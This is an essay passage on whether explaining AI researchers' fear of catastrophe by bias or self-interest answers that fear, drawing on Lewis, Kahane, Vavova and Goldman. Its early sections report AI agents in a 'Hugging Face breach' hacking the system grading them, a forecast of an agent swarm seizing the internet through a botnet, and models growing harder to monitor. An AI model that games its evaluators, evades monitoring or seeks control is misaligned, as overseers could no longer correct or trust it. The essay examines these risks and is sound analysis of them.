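Shumer also has an explanation for why other people hadn't noticed. @IT's *「今は嵐の前の静けさ」AI開発者が放つ警告*, a Japanese summary of the essay, reports his claim that free AI models are more than a year behind the paid ones. The blogger robertyjlai (2026), in *Something Big Is Happening*, translates a passage in which Shumer compares judging AI by a free chatbot to judging smartphones by a flip phone. In the same extracts, he insists that people in the industry are describing what has already happened to their own jobs, not making predictions.

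If free models are that far behind, many people's everyday experience of AI is out of date. But Shumer also predicts that AI will take over work in law, finance and medicine, as he saw it take over his programming. His experience may not carry over to those fields, because a programmer can run a program to see whether it works, whereas a lawyer may not discover for years that a contract was badly drafted. His essay is also mainly about jobs, so even a reader who accepts all of it learns little about the chance of extinction.

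### What company leaders said in 2026

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he joined the field in 2014 and was working on its risks by 2016, long before the current systems existed. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he warns against thinking about AI risks "in a quasi-religious way", a concern he shares with some of the critics.

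In 2026, Amodei changed his view of how fast AI companies should go. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that calls for a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about aligning more powerful ones. He gives two reasons for now wanting to slow down. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it was helping to build its next generation. The second is the Hugging Face breach, in which AI agents sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that was grading them. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

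On 30 November 2026 he proposed laws that would require independent testing and limit the speed at which AI can improve itself. A few hours later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They reasoned that even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*. Altman admitted that this was "not a natural position" for him.

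OpenAI also reported that its models had become harder to monitor as they became more capable. Researchers currently monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes out as it works. In Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, Brockman explains that this may become less effective if advanced models do more of their computation without writing it down. Korbak and colleagues, who were in open conflict with the company when they wrote, also describe a drop in monitorability. Their account makes the observation more credible than if only the company had reported it.

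### From present systems to later ones

Unlike the Hugging Face breach, which has already happened, Amodei's botnet is a forecast. It will come true only if models become much more capable, developers fail to correct the agents' behaviour in time, and defenders fail to stop the attack. People who work with the models have good evidence about the first condition, some about the second, and less about the third, because it depends on thousands of other organisations.

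Bengio admits that his expertise is limited here. He writes that AI researchers usually settle questions by running experiments, but nobody has experience of machines more intelligent than people, so there are no statistics about what is safe. Researchers have to reason more like social scientists, without special training in those methods. He thinks there is too much uncertainty either to be sure of doom or to ridicule the idea.

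Many insiders are also less certain than their public statements suggest. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says there is a real risk that AI will advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it. But the signers asked the US government only to support work on tools for slowing AI development, and the statement calls the likely speed-up in development hard to predict. The Decoder reports that one signer, Danny Sawyer of Google, thinks deliberate slowing could do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. The number of signatures therefore doesn't measure how many employees expect a catastrophe.

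### Commercial interest

As Ng argued, AI companies can profit from stressing the danger. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, notes that some readers took Amodei's September essay for a marketing ploy ahead of Anthropic's planned sale of shares to the public, which The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* also mentions. The leading companies need not lose much by slowing down if everyone does it together, and Amodei writes that this would let developers work on safety without giving up their commercial advantage.

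They can also benefit from playing down the danger. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that Amodei "has to take this position" that careful work can make the risks acceptable, because otherwise Anthropic's strategy of building AI to make it safer would be hard to justify. A chief executive who privately thought disaster was likely would have a strong reason to say publicly that good choices can make the risk very small. Lowering Amodei's estimate of the risk is therefore not a reliable way to correct for his interests, since the true figure might be higher.

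Actions that cost money are better evidence of sincerity than essays. OpenAI says it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, and Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. But The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that both companies kept releasing advanced models while calling for a slowdown. OpenAI also released figures on how well its models predict text, as a possible measure of progress, but InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they come from the company's internal code and that nobody else can verify them.

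Even sincere leaders may be wrong. The objection from commercial interest is much weaker against Hinton, who gave up his job at Google, and Bengio, who says he did not want to reach his conclusion.

### People close to AI who conclude otherwise

The people who test the strongest AI systems disagree about whether a catastrophe is coming, though they should mostly agree if working closely with AI revealed one. The disagreement among researchers also extends well beyond any one group. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the speed of that transformation will depend on how fast people and organisations change. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years, so researchers should also ask how to make testing faster. They say that many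 AI chief executives overlook these bottlenecks because they assume a superintelligence would remove them, and that some of the industry's strongest critics make the same assumption.

These researchers study AI agents directly. *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines the company's claim about its agents and argues for independent evaluation. Kapoor and colleagues have also tested whether agents can do AI research. Most such tests use tasks where success is easy to verify, and AI has improved rapidly on them. When Kapoor and colleagues gave agents open-ended research instead, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. The researchers plan to repeat the tests as models improve.

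Their result and Amodei's report that AI is speeding up AI development can both be true. Amodei says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI now writes most of the code at major AI companies. That could make human researchers much faster even if an agent can't yet do good research alone. The disagreement is mostly about what will happen next.

In an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor give an example of how closeness can mislead. A tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in internal validation but much worse in hospitals. Someone who had watched only the validation would have known the tool well and still misjudged its effects in hospitals. Similarly, staff at AI companies may be the first to learn what a model can do in a test, but not the first to learn what happens when a bank or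 a hospital uses it.

A defender of the insiders could fairly reply that independent researchers usually can't test unreleased models. Companies can address this by giving outsiders more access. Anthropic, for example, has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have the kind of access that employees have. If evaluators who arrived without the insiders' worries came to share them, that would be much stronger evidence than another statement from employees.

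### What a record of correct predictions would show

Researchers could test whether insiders predict AI's risks better than informed outsiders by asking both groups the same precise questions in advance and scoring their answers. A common measure is the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the probability a person gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If an event happens, a person who gave it an 80% chance scores 0.04, while a person who gave it 30% scores 0.49.

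Insiders would also have to forecast better than a simple trend line. METR, an independent evaluator, measures AI by the length of the tasks it can complete, counted in the time a human expert would need. @IT gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, and says task length had been doubling about every seven months. Someone with no contact with AI researchers could have extended that trend by a year and forecast tasks of about 16 hours (5 × 2^(12/7)).

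Hinton, Bengio, Shumer and Amodei have made individual forecasts rather than a series that has been scored for accuracy. Lockwood quotes one of the more precise forecasts, from January 2026, about AI that builds its own successor, in *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*.

| Forecast | Made | How it stands in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton: AI will soon get better at reasoning | May 2023 | Correct |
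| Bengio: human-level AI in 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence | 2023 | Period runs from 2028 to 2043 |
| Amodei: AI may be 1–2 years from building the next generation autonomously | January 2026 | Period runs from January 2027 to January 2028 |
| Shumer: the capability for massive disruption could exist by the end of the year | February 2026 | No agreed measure |
| Amodei: a misaligned swarm could take over the internet in 6–12 months | September 2026 | Period runs from March to September 2027 |

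One correct forecast out of five is too little to show that insiders foresee more than outsiders, many of whom also expected AI to improve. Some insiders say they have forecast poorly. In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* acknowledged that "most expert predictions have been wrong so far". Stephanie Chan, who has worked in AI for a decade, wrote in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that the speed of progress kept surprising her, however often she updated her predictions. If her predictions had been well calibrated, slow progress would have surprised her about as often as fast progress. Bengio was also surprised by how quickly AI mastered language. These are only a few people's recollections, but they count against both the idea that insiders can predict far ahead and the idea that working in the industry always makes people exaggerate how fast AI is improving.

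Even an excellent record of predicting AI capabilities would not show that someone is good at predicting harm. Evidence of that has to come from predictions of smaller harms, such as how often agents will attack systems without being told to. Amodei's botnet forecast is hard to score as worded, because a swarm that "could" take over the internet might never try. But independent evaluators could test the capability on an isolated network before September 2027.

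## The view that explaining a belief does not answer it

People could agree about what made some AI researchers worried and still disagree about whether the worry is justified. Some writers therefore object to explaining concern about AI by money, religion or childhood distress. They say critics who do this skip the question that matters, which is whether AI is dangerous.

### Lewis and Ezekiel Bulver

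C. S. Lewis, the novelist and Christian writer, gave this objection its best-known form in his essay "Bulverism", published in a short version in 1941 and a longer one in 1944. He criticized the followers of Freud and Marx. A Freudian could attribute people's admiration for Elizabeth I to a mother complex, and a Marxist could attribute their love of freedom to the profits it brings their class. Neither had to discuss whether Elizabeth was a great queen or whether freedom is a good thing.

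Lewis invented a founder for this method, Ezekiel Bulver. At the age of five, Bulver hears his father say, correctly, that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replies, "Oh you say that because you are a man." Bulver realises that he will never need to refute anyone, because he can assume that his opponents are wrong and then explain their error.

Lewis wanted people to show that a belief is false before explaining the error. Suppose a man does his accounts and concludes that he has a large balance at the bank. Someone who suspects wishful thinking has to check his sums, because the man would want the money whether or not he had it. His wishes are relevant only if the sums are wrong, in which case they may help explain how he made the mistake.

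Lewis thought the causes of a belief can matter, since he held that a belief is worthless if causes other than reasons account for it entirely. But the only way to find out whether a person also has good reasons is to look at the reasons.

The forum post *Paranoia, Cognitive Biases, and Catastrophic Thought Patterns* comes close to Bulver's method. It opens with the question of what type of personality is drawn to stories of the apocalypse. It then connects extreme fears about AI with paranoid personality disorder, obsessive-compulsive disorder and bipolar mania, but gives no evidence that people worried about AI have these conditions more often than others. It says much less about AI itself, mainly that the danger is hypothetical, that AI currently has no malice, and that people have often exaggerated the dangers of new technology. By contrast, it describes the fear of nuclear war as rational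 because people could observe the weapons.

But nuclear weapons were once hypothetical too. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, recalls that the physicist Enrico Fermi said "Nuts!" when Leo Szilard suggested that a chain reaction could be used to build such weapons. Fermi thought the possibility was too remote to investigate.

A reader who was no "AI doomer" responded to the post on paranoia by describing a scenario as a possibility, not a prediction. In it, AI disrupts American politics so badly that the United States stops protecting trade from pirates, no other country fills the gap, supply chains fail, and a great many people suffer. The reader also warned against confusing the collapse of a society with human extinction. Other people can dispute each step, for instance by arguing that another navy would take over, without knowing anything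 about the reader's mental health.

### The genetic fallacy and the circumstantial ad hominem

Bulverism often involves two mistakes that have older names in philosophy. One is the genetic fallacy, which Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, finds that textbooks define differently. Some count only rejecting a claim because of where it came from, while others also count accepting a claim for that reason. LibreTexts' *Genetic Fallacy* gives the example of someone who dismisses a senator's reasons because she got the idea from a dream.

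*Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021) describes a standard case of the fallacy, despite its title. When Western countries considered banning smoking in public, the tobacco industry drew attention to the fact that Nazi Germany had been the first country to do so, though who passed the first ban has no bearing on whether smoke harms bystanders.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* describes a circumstantial ad hominem as the allegation that self-interest, rather than good evidence, supports someone's position. Its example is a study by factory owners which finds that their pollution is within legal limits. The owners benefit from that result, but the measurements may still be sound. A McGraw Hill glossary defines the term more broadly, as any attempt to discredit a claim by referring to the circumstances of the person making it, whether or not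 that person stands to gain.

Someone who rejects AI risk because the idea began in science fiction commits the genetic fallacy, whoever is making the case today. Rejecting Amodei's warnings because he sells AI is a circumstantial ad hominem, since the objection is to his situation and not to where he got his ideas. The two fallacies overlap when a person's circumstances supposedly produced the belief, and Klement notes that some textbooks treat the genetic fallacy as a form of ad hominem for this reason. "You only believe that because you spend too long at a computer" commits both if the speaker concludes that the belief is false. It is also Bulverism if the speaker assumed from the start that the belief was false.

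These mistakes are all in the inference. It is reasonable to point out that Amodei sells AI, and a belief's origin can sometimes count against it, but neither fact refutes an argument.

### What an objection has to deny

In *AI Survival Stories* (2026), Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne analyse a two-premise argument for AI risk: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Splitting the second premise into steps makes it easier to see where people can disagree. The version below draws on an argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, set out in an appendix to *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023).

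1. People will build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, strategy and persuasion.
2. If people build such systems, some of the systems will pursue goals that conflict with human interests.
3. If some of the systems pursue such goals, they will seek power and permanently take control from humanity.
4. If AI systems permanently take control from humanity, that will be an existential catastrophe.
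5. Therefore, AI will cause an existential catastrophe.

The conclusion follows from the four premises, so anyone who thinks it is false must think at least one premise is false. Telling someone they spend too long at a computer doesn't contradict any of them, because the premises are about AI systems and the people who build them, not about the believer. All four could be true even if everyone who accepted them spent nearly all their time at a computer.

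Someone could reject the first premise by arguing that progress will stall before AI reaches these abilities, or that governments will ban the research in time. Evidence might include a slowdown despite heavy spending, or a treaty that countries were enforcing.

The second premise is false if developers can reliably give AI systems the goals they intend. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) points out that specifying precisely what people want an AI to do is difficult. A system might also learn a goal that matches the intended one throughout training but diverges from it once the system is in use. An objector could respond with experiments in which AI systems keep to their intended goals in situations unlike their training.

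Defenders of the third premise usually start by arguing that an AI has a reason to keep itself running whatever its goal is, because it can't achieve much once someone has switched it off. An objector can reply that this is far from showing that an AI would take over the world. Cappelen and colleagues have debated this with their critics, one of whom noted that such reasoning may not lead all the way to the destruction of humanity. Cappelen and colleagues also doubt that people could deter AI systems vastly more powerful than themselves. Neither side needs to explain why the other holds its view in order to argue these points.

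The fourth premise is partly a matter of values. Someone might accept that AI will take control and still think people could live well under it, perhaps better than they do now.

Few people are certain about any of these premises, so a more realistic version attaches a probability to each, on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. The probability of a catastrophe by this route is then

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄.

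Someone who gives the four premises probabilities of 80%, 50%, 40% and 95% should put the result at about 15%. If an objector persuades them to halve the third figure, the result falls to just under 8%. An objection can therefore succeed without showing that any premise is false, but the objector has to give a reason that concerns AI for changing one of the four numbers.

Refuting the argument would not show that AI is safe, because AI could lead to catastrophe in other ways. *Examining Popular Arguments* also describes accidents and misuse, such as people using AI to create a new and highly lethal pathogen, which doesn't require the AI to have goals of its own.

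### Explaining unconcern

Lewis called Bulverism a democratic game because everyone can play it. Critics of AI risk have offered half a dozen explanations for why people worry about it, but it is easy to produce as many for why people don't, often by appealing to the same motives.

| Motive | How it could produce concern | How it could produce unconcern |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Warnings bring in funds for safety research | An engineer's salary and shares depend on AI development continuing |
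| Pride | Preventing extinction would be extremely important work | Researchers don't want to believe that their life's work is harmful |
| Familiarity | A scenario seems obvious after people have heard it many times | AI seems harmless after years of helpful answers |
| Fear | A dread of death attaches itself to AI | The thought of extinction is too unpleasant to dwell on |

Some of the explanations on the right have evidence behind them. Bengio's account of looking the other way is first-hand testimony about pride. For familiarity, Yudkowsky describes research showing that people refuse to buy flood insurance even when it is heavily subsidised and costs far less than it is worth. A researcher suggested in 1962 that people on flood plains don't think they need to worry about losses greater than those from the floods they remember. Nobody remembers a human extinction, so the same habit would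 lead people to underestimate the risk of one.

Valentine, a former rationality trainer, thinks early distress drives much of the alarm about AI. In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, he recalls his father arguing that people who can't face their own death suppress the thought, and then see threats to everyone's existence in ordinary problems. But such people might equally refuse to think about everyone else's death, so the theory fits both those who often talk about extinction and those who avoid the subject.

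One of Valentine's readers suggested that believing in the apocalypse can be an excuse to avoid small, unpleasant tasks, such as paying bills or washing up. The same reasoning could explain disbelief just as easily, since someone who is sure there will be no apocalypse has an excuse to avoid large, unpleasant tasks, such as leaving a well-paid job.

Explaining why people hold a belief is not enough to refute it. The table lists ready explanations both for the belief that AI poses a serious risk of catastrophe and for the belief that it does not. If an explanation were enough to refute a belief, both beliefs would be false, but one of them has to be true.

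This argument works only against explanations offered without evidence. It shows that both sides' beliefs have plausible explanations, but one side could still be far more biased than the other. If researchers found that owning shares in an AI company greatly lowers people's estimates of risk, while a longing for significance hardly raises them, it would be reasonable to adjust for the shares and not for the longing, though the four premises would still need an answer.

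### The critics' reply

Critics can object that Lewis's example of a bank balance is too easy, because anyone who can add can check one, while few people can check whether an AI system's goals will survive its training. Yudkowsky thinks outsiders underestimate such problems. He once met a lawyer who had invented a theory of physics. When Yudkowsky told him that physics takes years of study, the lawyer replied that anyone who really understood it could explain it to their grandmother, and Yudkowsky asked whether he would advise a friend to represent himself in court.

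People who can't check an argument usually rely on experts, but here the experts disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers it an error to rely on only some of the authorities when they are divided. A member of the public therefore has to decide how much to trust each expert, and it would be strange to ignore the experts' incentives and habits of mind. Someone who lives near a factory and can't measure its pollution may sensibly ask for an independent test before relying on the owners' study. They would commit a fallacy only if they concluded, without a test, that the factory was breaking the law.

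Experts can't fully check the argument either. The 40% in the example above is a judgement, not the result of a calculation. Two researchers who know the same facts might estimate 4% and 80%, and there is no record that would show which of them is closer. If bias caused a mistake in a sum, anyone could find it, but bias in an estimate like this can go undetected. This seems to be the best reason for studying the psychology of the people who make the estimates, including those who make low ones.

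Attention is also limited, so people may reasonably leave a prediction of doom until last if its source has raised many false alarms. This is a decision about how to spend time, and the prediction remains unexamined. Yudkowsky points out that information is worth more when more is at stake, which suggests that claims about human extinction should be checked more than most. But anyone who wants attention can claim that everything is at stake.

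### Two exchanges about psychology

Readers of Valentine's post disagreed about how much these points justify. One reader found it implausible that childhood trauma had led a wide range of accomplished researchers, who had collected and weighed data, to the same conclusion. The trauma would have to cloud their judgement about AI but not about subjects where others can see whether they succeed.

Another reader agreed that the trauma theory was unlikely to fit, but offered Valentine a better argument. Ideas that promise doom or salvation spread easily because the stakes are so large, and people can't really feel the difference between a one-in-a-million chance and no chance. Many people may therefore believe such ideas and base serious decisions on them without much direct evidence. This argument has an advantage over most diagnoses of concern because it doesn't assume that anything is wrong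 with the believers.

The first reader replied that psychology might draw some people to AI safety, but doubted that it could explain why the field exists or give grounds for questioning its validity. This reader thought the debate already contained too much psychology and that people should get back to "the object level", meaning theory and evidence about AI itself.

Valentine answered that this partly misread him. He was claiming only that bad psychological influences are at work and make it harder to tell what is real. He hadn't refuted the arguments for AI risk, and he didn't want the field to disappear. He wrote that people can't know how much the easy spread of alarming ideas has raised the probability of doom until they seriously check. The complaint about too much psychology also surprised him, because almost everyone he hears talks only about the object level.

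Valentine's position avoids Bulverism, since he doesn't conclude that the fear is mistaken, but it is hard to act on. A reader who puts the risk at 10% and accepts everything Valentine says still doesn't know whether to change the figure to 9% or to 0.1%. In other replies to *Consider chilling out in 2028*, some readers tried to make the idea more testable. One suggested looking at how much people talk about when powerful AI will arrive. This reader argued that dates matter a great deal emotionally but much less for deciding what to do, so discussing them out of proportion to their practical importance would be some evidence for Valentine's view. Another reader asked why, even if the forecasts were distorted, anyone should favour trauma over all the other possible causes.

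A sceptic on a different forum ended up with a similarly limited claim. The sceptic's essay attributed the experts' belief in AI doom to a general foreboding about the future combined with motivated reasoning, but it also told readers to judge the argument on its merits. In reply to a critical comment, the sceptic agreed that "armchair psychoanalysis isn't really useful" but defended appealing to biases known to affect whole groups. For example, projects generally take longer than planned, so a client can add a few months to a builder's estimate without analysing the builder's psychology. The sceptic believed that experts generally overestimate the dangers of their own field. If they do, outsiders could correct for that in the same way. Unlike a psychological diagnosis, this correction is a specific amount that can be checked against past forecasts.

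Yudkowsky also prefers accusing people of specific biases to psychoanalysing them, because such accusations are harder to abuse. His example is the conjunction fallacy, which is judging a detailed story more probable than a simpler one it contains. Anyone who makes this accusation soon has to list the details that make the story less probable, and so returns to the argument. The accusation against the four-premise argument would be that people find each premise plausible and then treat the whole argument as equally plausible. They can check this by multiplying the probabilities, since four premises that each seem 80% likely have only about a 41% chance of all being true.

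## When the origin of a belief counts against it

The origin of a belief can show that the believer has no good reason to hold it, even though it can't show that the belief is false. Someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to believe that AI will cause a catastrophe might end up being right. But they have no good reason to be confident, and neither has a friend who knows about the coin and believes them anyway.

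Other causes support the beliefs they produce. White (2010) begins *You just believe that because* with his belief that a man called Tom has a baby boy. He believes it because he remembers that the child's name is Owen, usually a boy's name. The memory is both the cause of his belief and a good reason for it. So "you only believe that because you work at an AI company" could be a compliment or a criticism, depending on whether the job gives people evidence or merely makes them agree with their colleagues.

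### The form of a debunking argument

Philosophers use the term "debunking argument" for an argument that a belief is unjustified because the process that produced it does not track the truth. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out the basic form, in which S is a person, p is a claim and X is a cause:

1. Causal premise: X explains why S believes that p.
2. Epistemic premise: X is "off track", meaning that it does not track the truth.
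3. Therefore, S is not justified in believing that p.

One of Kahane's examples of an off-track process is a doting mother's love for her son. She admires whatever he does, and would admire him just as much if he did the opposite. A researcher with the same fault would worry about AI no matter what the experiments showed.

The conclusion concerns only S's justification. Kahane stresses that p may still be true, and that debunking a belief in p does not justify believing the opposite. The opposite belief may have a debunking explanation too.

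The causal premise is harder to establish than it looks, because the off-track cause has to explain the belief so fully that evidence played no part. Showing that the cause contributed isn't enough. Kahane points out that if Einstein had been a better musician, he might never have taken up physics or come to believe the theory of relativity. This is no reason to doubt relativity. Similarly, Hubinger might not put the chance of extinction above 10% if he had never worked at MIRI, but that alone is no reason to doubt his estimate. MIRI may have introduced him to arguments that he then assessed well.

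A belief with a bad origin can also gain good support later. Kahane discusses a suggestion that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease that is said to cause self-loathing. Even if they did, the disease might have driven Marx to look for good reasons, and those reasons might have kept him convinced. Kahane distinguishes this from rationalisation, in which the off-track influence also distorts the search for reasons. A debunker therefore has to explain why someone holds a belief now, as well as how they acquired it. Someone might start worrying about AI after watching *The Terminator* at twelve and still worry at forty because of experiments they have run since.

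Debunking arguments are most powerful when people can give no further reasons for a belief. Kahane is mainly interested in ethics, where people who keep asking for reasons eventually reach an intuition that nothing else supports. Debunking that intuition may leave the belief without support. Estimates of AI risk are partly like this, because the exact figures rest on judgement. If 40% feels right to a researcher, rather than 10%, because of their friends and colleagues, there may be nothing else to support the higher figure, although the reasons for taking the possibility seriously remain.

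### Undercutting defeaters

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* distinguishes two kinds of information that can make a belief unjustified. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the belief is false. For example, Mary sees what looks like a sheep in a field, but then the owner tells her there are no sheep there. An undercutting defeater removes the support for a belief without being evidence that it is false. For example, a visitor to a factory sees widgets that look red, then learns from the superintendent that red lamps are shining on them.

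The visitor has learned that looking at the widgets is no way to find out their colour, but hasn't learned that they are some other colour. As Kelp says of a similar case in *The Nature and Normativity of Defeat*, a surface under red light may well be red.

A debunking explanation of concern about AI, if it succeeds, is an undercutting defeater, meaning that it weakens the support for a belief without showing that the belief is false. One premise of the argument for catastrophe is that developers cannot reliably give AI systems the goals they intend. Proof that they can would be a rebutting defeater for that premise, whereas proof that a researcher's friends had talked him into accepting it would show only that his acceptance was a poor guide to whether it is true.

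Defeaters can be partial, and further information can defeat them. If only some of the lamps are red, the visitor should be less confident but needn't give up the belief. If someone carries a widget outside and it still looks red, the lamps are no longer a reason to doubt its color. The equivalent for AI would be a check by people outside the group under suspicion, such as embedded evaluators.

The visitor also needs a reason to believe the superintendent. Someone who only speculates that the lamps might be red does not give anyone a defeater, and many explanations of concern about AI are speculation of this kind.

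### Irrelevant influences

In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose to study at Oxford instead of Harvard. He later noticed that Oxford graduates of his generation tended to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, roughly the distinction between statements true by definition and statements true because of how the world is. Harvard graduates tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen suspected that he accepted the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, and this disturbed him.

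In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) uses Cohen's case to ask when such a discovery should change what someone believes. She defines an irrelevant influence as a factor that has affected a person's belief in a claim but does not bear on whether the claim is true. Every belief has some irrelevant influence in its history, so if they all destroyed justification, nobody would be justified in believing anything. But some, such as hypnosis, are clearly harmful.

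Vavova reports that White doubts whether irrelevant influences on a belief are a problem in themselves. White thinks Cohen's real problem is disagreement, since people as intelligent and well informed as Cohen have reached the opposite conclusion. White also considers a version of the story in which Harvard has no graduate students, but Cohen has good reason to think that if it did, they would reject the distinction. White grants that Cohen should still worry in this case, but thinks the reason is again disagreement.

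Vavova disagrees. Even if a whole population shared a bias and nobody dissented, evidence of the bias would still be a reason for doubt. Disagreement and irrelevant influences also tend to indicate different kinds of mistake. If two people add up a bill and get different totals, one of them has probably made a one-off mistake, whereas a link between people's schools and their opinions suggests a systematic error. She treats both as kinds of evidence that one has made an error.

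Her main example is an imaginary experiment. You watch a short video, read some data on pet therapy for chronically ill elderly patients, and leave convinced that it works. Then the experimenters write to say that the video shown to half the participants contained hidden cues, which led all of those participants to find the data convincing. They can't tell you which video you saw. You should now be less confident. You can't reply that you must have seen the ordinary video because pet therapy works and you believe it works, since that reply relies on the belief in question.

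The experimenters may have their own biases, but they have no particular reason to think that someone has tampered with their judgement, whereas you have learned that there is a 50% chance that someone tampered with yours. Vavova concludes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the belief itself or on the arguments for it, and being mistaken includes being unreliable or overconfident.

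White rejects a stricter rule, under which people need independent evidence that they are *not* mistaken. He thinks this rule leads to general scepticism, since nobody can check all their beliefs without relying on some of them. He infers that people must sometimes be entitled to trust their own reasoning without such evidence. Vavova agrees that the stricter rule goes too far, but says her weaker one avoids general scepticism without letting the participant dismiss the experimenters' letter.

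Her rule applies to AI researchers. Suppose a student has offers from two equally good research groups, one where nearly everyone fears extinction and one where hardly anyone does, and picks the worried group because it is closer to home. Five years later she is worried too. She had no reason to think the worried group would judge the risk better, so once she realizes this, she should become less confident. The same goes for a student who chose the calm group. To trust her own group more, the worried student needs a reason that doesn't depend on AI being dangerous, such as learning that members of the calm group lose their funding when they express concern.

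In its basic form, Kahane's test is more demanding than Vavova's because the off-track cause must leave no room for evidence. Kahane concludes that a belief with such a cause is unjustified. Vavova requires only some probability of error, and how much you should revise the belief depends on how probable and how serious the error is. A 30% chance of having seen the hidden cues should still trouble you, though less than a 70% chance would. Kahane also allows for a proportional loss of justification when an influence is only partial. Few people think social pressure fully explains a researcher's view of AI, so the graded version is usually the relevant one.

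Vavova's rule doesn't always determine which way to revise a belief. Someone whose friends are alarmed about AI and whose savings are in an AI company's shares may have reason to suspect bias in both directions without knowing which is stronger. Yarandi (2023) argues in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors* that irrelevant factors can matter even when they are not defeaters, because they can be a reason to re-examine a belief rather than drop it.

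### Experts as witnesses and as authors of arguments

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, Alvin Goldman discusses how a layperson could choose between two experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence that might help: the experts' arguments, the views of other experts, third-party assessments of the two (including the qualifications they hold), their interests and biases, and their track records. A claim that immersion distorts someone's judgement belongs with interests and biases. If other experts have had the same kind of immersion, the claim also affects how much weight their agreement should get.

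The origin of an expert's belief has much less effect on the strength of their arguments than on the value of their testimony. When people reason that Hinton understands neural networks and is worried, so there is probably something to worry about, they treat his concern as evidence, and they need to know whether his judgment is reliable. When Carlsmith publishes an argument with numbered premises, other people can examine the premises, and the argument is equally good whoever wrote it.

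Derek Parfit made a similar point about attitudes that everyone shares, such as caring less about past pain than future pain. Kahane quotes him as saying that an evolutionary explanation of such an attitude neither supports nor undermines the claim that it is justified. But the explanation does undermine the argument that the attitude is justified because everyone has it, since everyone would have it whether or not it was justified. Kahane thinks this concedes too little to debunkers, since some beliefs have only intuition to support them. But Parfit's point seems right for claims supported by public arguments. An explanation of why researchers agree can make their agreement worthless as evidence without weakening the arguments for their view.

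People can't simply add the weight of an argument to the weight of an expert's authority. *Argument Screens Off Authority* gives an example in which one piece of evidence alone would make someone 90% confident in a claim and another alone would make them 9% confident. How confident they should be after learning both depends on how the two pieces of evidence are related, which those figures don't show. Suppose an expert is worried only because of one argument, and a listener has understood and assessed every step of it. The argument then screens off the expert's authority, meaning that the expert's worry gives the listener no further information and its origin no longer matters.

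Few people are in that position. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if a layperson can't tell from personal knowledge whether it is true, and he expects experts' arguments to contain many such statements. A listener can still learn indirectly from how experts argue. If one answers every objection and the other repeatedly fails to, this is some sign that the first knows more. But Goldman warns that quick, polished answers may show only practice at debating.

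Most readers rely on AI experts both for arguments they can judge themselves and for claims they have to take on trust. They can decide for themselves whether losing control to AI would be a catastrophe even if people lived comfortably under it, but they mostly have to trust someone about whether training gives AI systems the goals that developers intend. A discount for bias should apply only to the claims they take on trust.

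### How much bias weakens testimony

The size of the discount depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose the risk from AI is either high or low, and a listener starts with a 10% probability that it is high. An expert in the field will be concerned with probability 0.6 if the risk is high and 0.2 if it is low. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3. When the listener learns that the expert is concerned, the probability of high risk becomes

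(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.06 / 0.24 = 25%.

Now suppose the listener learns that half of these experts would be concerned whether the risk is high or low, because of their social surroundings, while the other half judge as before. If the risk is high, the probability that an expert is concerned is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. If it is low, the probability is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. The ratio falls to 1.33, and the probability of high risk falls to about 13%.

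| Experts concerned whatever the truth | Concerned if risk is high | Concerned if risk is low | Likelihood ratio | Probability of high risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
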